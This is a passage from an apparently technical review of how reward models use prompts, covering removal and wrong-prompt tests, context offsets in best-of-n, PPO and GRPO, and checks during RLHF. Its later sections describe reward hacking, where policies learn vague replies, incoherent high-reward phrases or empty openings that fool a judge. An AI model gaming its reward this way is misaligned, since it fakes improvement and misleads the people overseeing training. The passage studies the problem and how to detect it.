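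Modrzejewski and Radzikowski partially repeated the removal test with 17 other reward models. When they kept only the last user turn, the final response's score moved by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the model. The earlier turns clearly affect these models' scores, but we can't tell from these shifts how many rankings changed.

### Removing the question from a mathematics problem

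*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies the removal and replacement tests to four reward models for mathematics. For each problem, a language model wrote several solutions and the reward model picked one. The two Skywork models chose from 16 solutions and the two Llama models from eight. The table gives the share of correct picks, averaged over four sets of problems. The Llama models judged solutions from a much weaker language model, which explains their lower figures.

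| Input to the reward model | Skywork, 1.5B | Skywork, 7B | Llama, outcome scores | Llama, process scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Another problem's question | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| Second half of the solution removed | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |

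Removing the question lowered the smaller Skywork model's result from 66.5 to 66.1, and Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend little on the question. But selection had improved on the first row by only 2.1 points, so even losing the whole gain would have been a small drop. Without the question, the four models lost between 7% and 29% of the gain from selection. The smallest differences could also be due to chance. On MATH500, the smaller Skywork model got three more of the 500 problems right without the question.

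In the row with another problem's question, the larger Skywork model lost nearly all of its gain, and both Llama models did worse than no selection. These models' scores therefore depend at least partly on the question, since otherwise changing it would not have changed which solutions they picked.

A more plausible explanation is that the models infer the question from the solution. A worked solution usually includes the problem's numbers and what they stand for, so a reader can check the arithmetic without seeing the problem. A solution paired with the wrong question looks irrelevant, and the scores no longer separate good solutions from bad ones.

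Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the questions with random ones. This changed the smaller Skywork model's scores more than removing or swapping the question did, especially on GSM8K. They take this as a sign that reward models check consistency instead of understanding the problem. But a solution to the original problem is usually wrong once the numbers change, so its score should change. They measured the absolute size of the change, which doesn't show whether the scores fell, and they didn't test whether the model could find a correct solution for the new numbers.

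Solutions that answer a slightly misread question would be a better test of whether a model needs the question. For example, if the question states that Tom has 12 apples and gives away 5, a solution might state that he gives away 3 and correctly calculate that 9 are left. The solution is internally consistent, so a scorer can detect the error only by reading the question. Such solutions may be too rare in an ordinary sample to affect the averages in the table.

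### Wrong prompts and chat responses

The replacement test gives apparently opposite results for chat responses, depending on what the researcher measures. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took preference pairs from the training data of an 8-billion-parameter reward model and replaced each prompt with random others from the same dataset. The gap between the scores of the two responses stayed close to its original value. They conclude that the responses largely determine the gap.

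Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead measured how far a single response's score falls when the response is paired with a wrong prompt. They paired each response in HelpSteer2's validation data with four random prompts from other records, and then with three prompts that were on a related subject but asked for something else. The table gives the average fall, measured in standard deviations of the original scores.

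| Reward model | Fall, random prompt | Fall, related prompt | Own prompt scored above all four random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 2.16 | 99% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 3.60 | 2.55 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 1.08 | 88% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.65 | 1.90 | 99% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 2.16 | 99% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 1.77 | 94% |

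These are large falls, and guessing would put the own prompt first only 20% of the time. All six models clearly use the prompt.

The two results are compatible. Suppose two responses score 4.0 and 2.5 with their own prompt, and 1.0 and −0.4 with a wrong one. Both scores fall by about 3 because both responses are now off topic, but the gap between them only shrinks from 1.5 to 1.4. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that tests based on the gap cancel any shift that the two scores share. A reward model can therefore be very good at detecting off-topic responses and still rely on style to choose between two on-topic ones. In RLHF, the ability to choose between on-topic responses matters more, because the policy's responses are usually on topic.

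Two controls make the large falls more convincing. When every prompt had the same fixed reply, the original prompt beat the random ones no more often than chance, so the falls don't come from some prompts getting higher scores in general. In the other control, removing the end marker from the input reduced the fall by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of the five models that use one. A model that seems to ignore the context may only be receiving its input in the wrong format, so the developer should rule that out before retraining.

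The researchers also replaced every prompt with one generic instruction, such as "Please respond." With the real prompts, the correlation between a model's average score for a prompt and the average human rating in HelpSteer was between 0.40 and 0.58. With the generic instruction, it fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The responses alone evidently gave the models little information about which prompts had received good answers.

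The labels used in training also affect the result. In small models trained on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, replacing the prompt with a random one lowered the score by about 2.8 standard deviations after training on ratings and by about 2.0 after training on comparisons. This may be because a drop in score that both responses share doesn't change the comparison loss.

### Training the model to attend to the context

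Besides the changes to the training data described earlier, researchers have tried to make reward models use the context by changing the training itself. The method proposed by Dou and colleagues, AttnRM, adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) − (β/2)[Z(x, y⁺) + Z(x, y⁻)] + (γ/2)[J(x, y⁺) + J(x, y⁻)]

Z is the average attention score that the final end marker gives to the context tokens, across all layers. A larger Z lowers the loss, so training pushes the model to attend more to the context. J measures how unevenly the attention is spread over those tokens. Without J, the model could raise Z by attending heavily to a few words that happen to be useful in the training data. The researchers set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.2.

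Only some of a long context is relevant to judging the responses, so they divide it into ten equal segments and have a language model mark the relevant ones. Only tokens in those segments count towards Z and J. Marking the segments helped when GPT-4o compared policies trained with each reward model. Excluding ties, the AttnRM policy beat the standard model's policy in 63.8% of comparisons when GPT-4o had marked the segments, and in 57.5% when all segments counted.

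AttnRM raised average accuracy from 58.8% to 60.7% on four sets of preference pairs from outside the training data. Better use of the context may explain only part of this small gain, because WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models and does nothing specific about the context, reached 60.1%. Using both methods gave 60.9%, only 0.2 points more than AttnRM alone, so the two may largely correct the same errors.

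The result for summaries is more encouraging, because a good summary has to match its document. The policy trained with AttnRM won 62 of 100 comparisons against the one trained with the standard model and lost 29. It won 38 and lost 22 on helpful dialogue. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons.

The edited conversations, unlike these figures, directly measure whether the score depends on the context. When the question changed, AttnRM lowered the score of the meal-planning response from 2.89 to 1.57, while the standard model lowered it by only 0.15. The laptop example is less clear, since AttnRM's score rose slightly, from 1.37 to 1.41. All the experiments used one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, so a developer using a different one should repeat the four runs before and after training.

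### Splitting the reward into two parts

Mao and colleagues try to measure how much of each preference comes from the responses alone. They split the gap between two scores into a prompt-free part, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part, which is the rest. These correspond roughly to f and h in the earlier decomposition of the score.

To find the prompt-free part d for two responses, they keep the responses fixed, calculate the gap Δr(x′) for many prompts x′, and look for the d that satisfies

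average of σ(Δr(x′) − d) = ½

Once d has been subtracted, the model should on average favor neither response before it is given the prompt. The left side falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search can find d without training another model.

Suppose the gaps for three equally likely prompts are 3, 1 and −1. Subtracting d = 1 leaves 2, 0 and −2, which the logistic function converts to probabilities of 0.881, 0.5 and 0.119. These average ½, so the prompt-free part, d, is 1. If the first prompt is the real one, its gap of 3 consists of a prompt-free part of 1 and a prompt-related part of 2. The logistic function limits the effect of extreme values. If the first gap were 9 instead of 3, the plain average would rise from 1 to 3, but d would rise only to 1.35.

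The average gives more weight to prompts that were likely to produce the two responses, which is a problem when the responses are specific. If both discuss the height of the Eiffel Tower, very few prompts could have led to them, so nearly the whole gap between their scores counts as prompt-free, even if the scores depended on how well each response fit the question. Mao and colleagues accept that the split may not match the true values, because it assumes that the two parts add up. For this reason, they don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

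Instead, they use d to decide which pairs to train on. At each step, they train the model on pairs with a small or negative d and save the others for later. When d is large and positive, the model already scores the right response higher without the prompt, so more training on that pair would mostly strengthen the shortcut. When d is negative, the model scores the wrong response higher without the prompt, and training on the pair corrects this.

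They compared this method with ordinary training and with Liu, Xiong and colleagues' method, which adds responses from other prompts. All three used 300,000 preference pairs.

| Training | RewardBench, Llama-3-8B | RewardBench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72% | 66% |
| With responses from other prompts | 77% | 70% |
| Pairs chosen by prompt-free gap | 82% | 75% |

The new method also led to better choices in a separate test, where the reward models were trained on SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers. When the reward model picked the best of 32 responses, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.8% with ordinary training, 41.1% with training that used responses from other prompts, and 44.7% with the new method.

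These are good results, but RewardBench doesn't test whether changing the prompt reverses the preference. Another of their experiments comes closer to doing so. They took pairs from the same Reddit data, added an instruction to make the response as long or as short as possible, and reversed the label to match the instruction. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the original pairs alone scored 52.0% on RewardBench. Adding the reversed pairs lowered the score to 46.4%, and choosing pairs by their prompt-free gap raised it to 51.6%.

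The researchers explain that their method gave priority to the original pairs, which were harder to learn. The recovery may therefore come largely from avoiding the reversed pairs, and it doesn't show that the model learned to follow the instruction. The drop to 46.4% suggests a risk in adding preference reversals to a training set. If the reversed label depends on something as simple as length, a small model may just learn a new preference about length.

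*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that aims only to remove known biases. The method trains a small second network to predict a bias, such as which response is longer, from the reward model's hidden states, and then trains the reward model to make this prediction difficult. The developer has to name each bias in advance, and a reward model without those biases could still ignore the prompt.

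### What the benchmarks measure

Most reward-model benchmarks, including *RewardBench 2* (2025), test whether a model can identify the better response to a given prompt. A model needs the prompt for many of these comparisons, but its overall score doesn't show how many it could have got right from the responses alone.

Some preferences in these comparisons have nothing to do with the prompt and would remain if it were removed. *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models slightly favour responses written by the language model they were built from, or by another model in the same family. This held even after the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

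It is also hard to tell which response in an ordinary pair is preferred from how well each fits the prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a "prompt decoder", which works backwards from a response to its prompt. On 300 pairs, 200 of them from RewardBench 2, the decoder distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones only about half the time, as we would expect if both responses fit the prompt about equally well.

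The tests that isolate the context keep the responses fixed and change the prompt or the criterion instead.

| Test | What changes | Result for a scorer that ignores the context |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | The response | Unknown, but can be better than guessing |
| Reasonable Preference Reversal | The criterion or scenario | Exactly 50% |
| *RMGAP* | The prompt, which asks for a particular style | 25% |
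| Random wrong prompts | The prompt, which becomes irrelevant | 20% with four wrong prompts |

Random wrong prompts are the easiest of these tests, and success on them is little evidence of success on the others. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B almost always identified the right prompt among random ones, but averaged only about 70% on *RMGAP*, where every prompt is on topic. Ordinary reward models did barely better than chance on Shen and colleagues' near-identical instructions. Current models seem much better at detecting that a response is off topic than at detecting that it gets one requirement wrong.

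Even *RMGAP* covers only some of the ways context can matter. It excludes prompts that assign a role to the model, such as those containing "you are" or "imagine", and includes only English text. A developer whose system prompts define a role, or whose users write in other languages, needs separate tests.

There is little evidence about the newest models. Dou and colleagues tested a model built on Llama-3.1-8B, and the four mathematics models that Xu and colleagues tested date from 2024. The six models in the table of wrong prompts are from 2024 and 2025. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, however, included two recent commercial models as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. They measured the share of the variation in the judges' scores that lay between prompts. Replacing the prompts with a fixed instruction changed this share by less than 0.06.

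That suggests neglect of the prompt but doesn't prove it, because responses to the same prompt resemble one another and can get similar scores even when the judge never sees the prompt. The measurement also can't show whether a judge would notice a change to one fact. A developer who wants to use a 2026 model as a scorer can test this with edited contexts from the intended application. A hundred of them are enough to tell a model like A in the first table from one like B.

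## Using the scores to rank responses and train a model

A reward model's score is useful only in comparison with something else, such as another score, a threshold or an average. Training on comparisons leaves the context offset g(x) undetermined, but the offset cancels when both sides of the comparison share a context. Otherwise it remains, and a reward model that correctly ranks every pair of responses to the same context can still lead to the wrong decision.

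| Use | Effect of the context offset |
|---|---|
| Pick the best of several responses to one context | None |
| Train a policy with PPO | Same optimal policy, but noisier training |
| Train a policy on scores relative to other responses to the same context | None |
| Compare two policies' average scores on the same prompts | None |
| Compare average scores on different prompts | Can change the result |
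| Filter a dataset with one threshold | Can change the result |
| Send each prompt to the model with the highest expected score | None |
| Call a larger model when a score falls below a threshold | Can change the result |

### Picking the best of several responses

In best-of-n, the policy generates n responses to one context, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change which response it keeps. For example, if three responses score 1.4, 0.2 and −0.6, adding 10 gives 11.4, 10.2 and 9.4, so the first response still has the highest score.

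The size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter either. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a reward model used to pick good responses only has to learn the reward up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change that preserves the order. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which studies coding agents, proves the same for keeping the best k attempts of a group.

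Best-of-n needs no further training, but every request takes about n times as much compute. Training the policy moves the extra compute to a single training run.

### The optimal policy under a penalty

Policy training usually maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model ρ. For one context, the optimal policy is

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

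where Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is optimal, rewrite the objective for any policy π as

average score − β KL(π, ρ) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* gives the maximum.

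Adding g(x) to every score multiplies each exponential and Z(x) by exp(g(x) / β), so π* doesn't change. For example, suppose ρ gives two responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their scores are 1 and 2, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its score gives 1.63 and 2.96, so the optimal policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. If the scores are 11 and 12 instead, both products are about 22,000 times larger, but the optimal policy's probabilities are the same.

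The gaps between scores matter here, unlike in best-of-n. Doubling the scores to 2 and 4 changes the probabilities to 0.17 and 0.83, just as halving β would. A developer who replaces the reward model therefore usually has to choose β again.

The offset also doesn't affect DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) proves this for any loss that depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt.

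### Noise in PPO

The offset doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can make that policy harder to reach. Policy-gradient methods sample a response and multiply its reward by the gradient of its log-probability. This gradient averages to zero over all responses, so an offset changes individual updates but not their average.

Suppose a policy has two possible responses, each with a probability of 0.5, and one parameter that makes the first response more likely as it increases. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second. If the responses score 1 and 0, a single sample gives an update of 0.5 or 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding 10 to both scores changes the updates to 5.5 and −5. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is 5.25, so the developer would need 441 times as many samples to estimate the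 average update with the same precision.

PPO reduces this noise by subtracting the value model's prediction of the reward. If the value model predicts 10.5 in the example, both possible updates are 0.25 and the noise disappears. If it predicts 7.5, the updates are 1.75 and −1.25. The value model therefore has to learn each context's offset, and its errors remain in the updates as noise. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that adding an offset to the reward changes PPO's policy gradient but not DPO's.

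Standardising scores across a whole batch leaves the differences between contexts in place, because it subtracts the same number from every score. It also divides every score by a standard deviation that includes those differences. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each context and the offsets between contexts have a standard deviation of 3, the total standard deviation is about 3.2, and a gap of 1 between two responses shrinks to about 0.3. With β unchanged, this has the same effect as making the penalty about three times as strong.

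### Subtracting the mean of a group

A more direct solution is to sample several responses to the same context and compare them. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group. Li and colleagues note that GRPO also doesn't need PPO's value model, which makes training simpler to run.

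If four responses score 1.4, 0.2, −0.6 and 1.0, their mean is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves 0.9, −0.3, −1.1 and 0.5. Adding an offset of 10 to every score also raises the mean by 10, so the results are the same. No network has to predict the offset, because subtracting the group mean removes it exactly.

Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can amplify tiny differences. Scores of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 become about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, as if the first response were clearly better than the last. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models often give nearly identical scores within a group, especially late in training, when the responses have become more alike.

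Subtracting the group mean removes only g. If the reward model gives higher scores to long or confident responses in every context, that effect is part of f, the quality a response has in any context, so subtracting the mean does not remove it.

### One threshold for many contexts

To filter a dataset, a developer usually keeps every response that scores above a threshold. The example below shows how this can fail when a reward model was trained only on comparisons. The model's offset is 3 for an easy question and −1 for a hard one, and the score is that offset plus 1 for a good response or minus 1 for a bad one.

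| Context | Response | Score | Kept with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Good | 4 | Yes |
| Easy question | Bad | 2 | Yes |
| Hard question | Good | 0 | No |
| Hard question | Bad | −2 | No |

The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the filter keeps the bad response to the easy question and drops the good response to the hard one. No other threshold works, because any threshold low enough to keep the good response to the hard question (0 or lower) also keeps the bad response to the easy one.

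Average scores have the same problem when the prompts change. If the share of easy questions rises from 50% to 70%, the average score rises by 0.8 even if the responses are no better. Comparing two policies on the same prompts avoids this, because each prompt's offset enters both averages. A developer who plots the average reward during training should therefore score the same set of prompts each time.

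### Predicting a model's expected reward

Much of the offset seems to follow from the prompt, although it could in principle be arbitrary. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* tests whether a simple predictor can estimate a language model's average score on a prompt before the model answers it.

The researchers took 4,000 prompts, divided equally between chat, instruction following, mathematics and code. Five language models each wrote 32 responses to every prompt. Three reward models, all trained on comparisons, scored the responses. For each combination of language model and reward model, the researchers trained a linear predictor on half the prompts to estimate the average score from a vector representing the prompt, then tested it on the other half. The table shows the share of variance explained, where a negative value means the predictor did worse than always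 guessing the average.

| Reward model | All prompts | Within one category |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant-RM | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| GRM-2B-RM | 0.29 to 0.45 | −0.21 to 0.61 |
| InternLM-RM | 0.22 to 0.44 | −0.14 to 0.36 |

The comparison loss doesn't guarantee any of this. The paper offers two speculative explanations. A single scale for all prompts may be the easiest to learn when a network trains on many prompts with few responses to each, and some responses, such as refusals, may get low scores whatever the prompt.

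An offset can be predictable without being correct. A reward model that added two points to every response to a coding prompt for no reason would also have a predictable average. The predictors could be predicting only the offset, so the variance explained doesn't show that they can predict which language model is better for a prompt.

Routing tests this more directly. The router sends each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted reward after subtracting a penalty for the model's size. All the candidate models receive the same prompt, so the true offset cancels when the router compares them. The reward predictors use ridge regression, a kind of linear regression. If they are all trained on the same prompts, they add the same predicted offset to every model's estimate, so the predicted offset cancels too.

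The router gave a better trade-off between reward and cost than using any one model for all prompts. It did about as well as Zooter, a more complex router, and adding a new language model to it requires training just one more predictor. With two of the three reward models, it also beat a router that knew each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. This is good evidence that the predictions capture differences between models. However, the main test measured success with the same reward models that supplied the training scores, so it doesn't show that people would prefer the results. In another test, on multiple-choice questions, the reward was whether the answer was correct, and the router again beat the other practical methods.

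Another kind of router tries a small model first and calls a larger one if the answer scores too low. It applies the same threshold in every context, so the offset matters. With the scores in the earlier example, the router would accept a bad answer to an easy question and call the larger model to replace a good answer to a hard one.

### Putting scores on a common scale

The developer can remove the offset before filtering by centring the scores, which means subtracting the context's average from each one. In the threshold example, this gives both good responses a score of 1 and both bad ones −1. But centring also removes real differences in quality between contexts. If every response to one question is good and every response to another is bad, the filter keeps about half of each.

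A context with only one response has no useful average, but the developer can generate reference responses to the same context and subtract their average score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. They kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores and averaged their human ratings, which were on a 0 to 4 scale. Random selection would give an average of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73. With raw scores, the sets chosen by six reward models averaged between 3.20 and 3.33.

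They then subtracted the average score of 12 reference responses, written by two other language models, from each score. This centring kept the order within each prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected set for all six reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it replaced half the selected responses. The new ones had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced. Centring also worsened results for all six models in a test of instruction following, and for five in a test of summaries.

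Three of the six models learned from comparisons, so an offset can contain useful information even if the loss doesn't constrain it. A centred score shows whether a response is better than what the reference models would write for that prompt, not whether it is good. Centring may do less harm when average quality hardly varies between prompts, as in HelpSteer2.

Training on ratings constrains the offset directly. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on HelpSteer ratings, with and without the part of the loss that matches each prompt's average score to its average rating. The models trained without it ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% accuracy instead of 75.3%), but the responses they selected had an average rating 0.12 points lower. Accuracy on pairs is so a poor guide to which model is the better filter. The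 benefit of using the better filter is less certain, because a preliminary comparison found no difference between policies trained on data selected with raw scores and those trained on data selected with centred scores.

A developer who already has a reward model can rate a few hundred responses from the intended data and use those ratings to set the threshold. The developer has to repeat this for each new source of data. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half, but 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* raises another option, training on comparisons between responses to different prompts. These comparisons would constrain the differences between offsets, but annotators may find them hard to make, for example when comparing a poem with a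 proof.

### Responses that score well whatever the prompt

Training a policy to maximize a reward model's score can expose weaknesses in the reward model that an ordinary test set rarely reveals. If the score depends mostly on f, the policy can raise its reward by writing the same kind of response to every prompt.

Suppose the starting model gives a vague, polite reply to any question with probability 0.001, and the reward model scores this reply 3 and a proper answer 1. In best-of-16, the vague reply appears among the samples 1.6% of the time. Under the optimal policy, its probability is 0.7% with a penalty weight of β = 1 and 96% with β = 0.2. A flaw in the reward model that barely affects best-of-n can therefore determine most of the replies from a policy trained with a weak penalty.

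*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes several versions of this in responses from ordinary PPO training. Some responses put high-reward phrases into incoherent text, some were far too long, and some were on topic but didn't do what the user asked. In one case, the user wanted a price comparison with Las Vegas and received a long text about Caribbean travel. A reward model that only detects whether a response is on topic would miss this failure.

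Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, tried to measure the loss of relevance by comparing how well a language model can predict a response with and without its context. If the context barely improves the prediction, the response probably has little to do with the context. They also calculated how much the total size of the policy's hidden state shrinks in the last layer, which they call energy loss. Energy loss rose during PPO training, and responses with unusually high energy loss tended to depend less on the context and to be the ones GPT-4 identified as reward hacking.

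Their theory gives only an upper limit on relevance. This limit falls as energy loss rises, but only up to a certain point, so the measurements are stronger evidence. Penalising changes in energy loss also improved the policy. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses 76% of the time and those of ordinary PPO 7% of the time. Against PPO with a KL penalty, the figures were 59% and 11%. The KL penalty also largely prevented reward hacking, but Miao and colleagues found that it limited the policy's improvement.

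In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that one process reward model hardly changed its scores when they replaced a problem with an unrelated one. A policy trained on those scores learned to avoid errors by writing almost nothing. A second model gave much lower scores to mismatched solutions, but the policy trained on it wrote elaborate, flawed reasoning, so penalizing mismatches isn't enough protection.

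Judges have similar weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy collapsed to short openings with no answer, which the judge accepted. Response length fell below 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) uses a reward based on a language model's answers to questions about a solution. It reports that late in training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the reasoning became formulaic and detached from the task. Including known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

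Another approach is to update the reward model as the policy changes. Huang and colleagues (2026) feed the policy's hidden states into the reward model and retrain a small part of it at every step. This raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 points over ordinary RLOO. However, the new training pairs consist of the responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest. If it gives the highest score to a vague reply, the update will reinforce the mistake.

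### What to monitor during training

A developer will see the reward rise whether the policy is improving or exploiting the reward model. The wrong-prompt test also works as a check during training. The developer scores the policy's current responses with their own prompts, then with the same prompts shuffled among the responses, and compares the average scores. Both averages contain the same responses and prompts, so f and g cancel in the difference, leaving only the effect of matching each response to its prompt.

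Suppose that early in training the responses score an average of 1.0 with their own prompts and −2.0 with shuffled ones, a difference of 3.0. Later they average 2.5 and 0.8, a difference of 1.7. The reward has risen by 1.5, but the policy is moving towards responses that score well with any prompt. This check requires one extra reward model pass per response. It can't detect an on-topic response that fails to answer the question if the reward model doesn't penalize that failure. People or an independent scorer should therefore also review a sample of responses to the same fixed set of prompts.

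Response length is even easier to track. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a policy trained on a single example that rewarded bare final answers. Its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46 in 58 steps, mostly within the first 20. Accuracy fell later, eventually dropping from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH500. An increase in length can also be a warning.

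Scores for individual responses can't show that a policy has begun to write nearly the same thing every time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends looking at the whole set of responses to see how diverse they are, what range of tasks they cover, and whether performance drops when the prompts are paraphrased. For a conditional reward model, the most relevant comparison is between responses to different prompts. If these responses become more alike while the prompts stay as varied, the policy is probably using the context less.

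*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this. Its reward model turns each response into a vector, and the method measures how far that vector lies from those of the starting model's responses. A response counts as an outlier if less than 1% of the starting model's responses would be expected to lie that far away. The share of outliers should be near 1% at first, and a sharp rise is a reason to stop training. The method requires the paper's kind of reward model. An outlier may also be a new kind of good response, so it is worth reading some before discarding the policy.

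If these checks show a problem, going back to an earlier version of the policy undoes the damage but leaves the flaw in the reward model. To address the flaw, the developer can label some of the exploitative responses as worse than proper answers to the same prompts, add these pairs to the reward model's training data, and repeat the shuffled-prompt check before resuming policy training.
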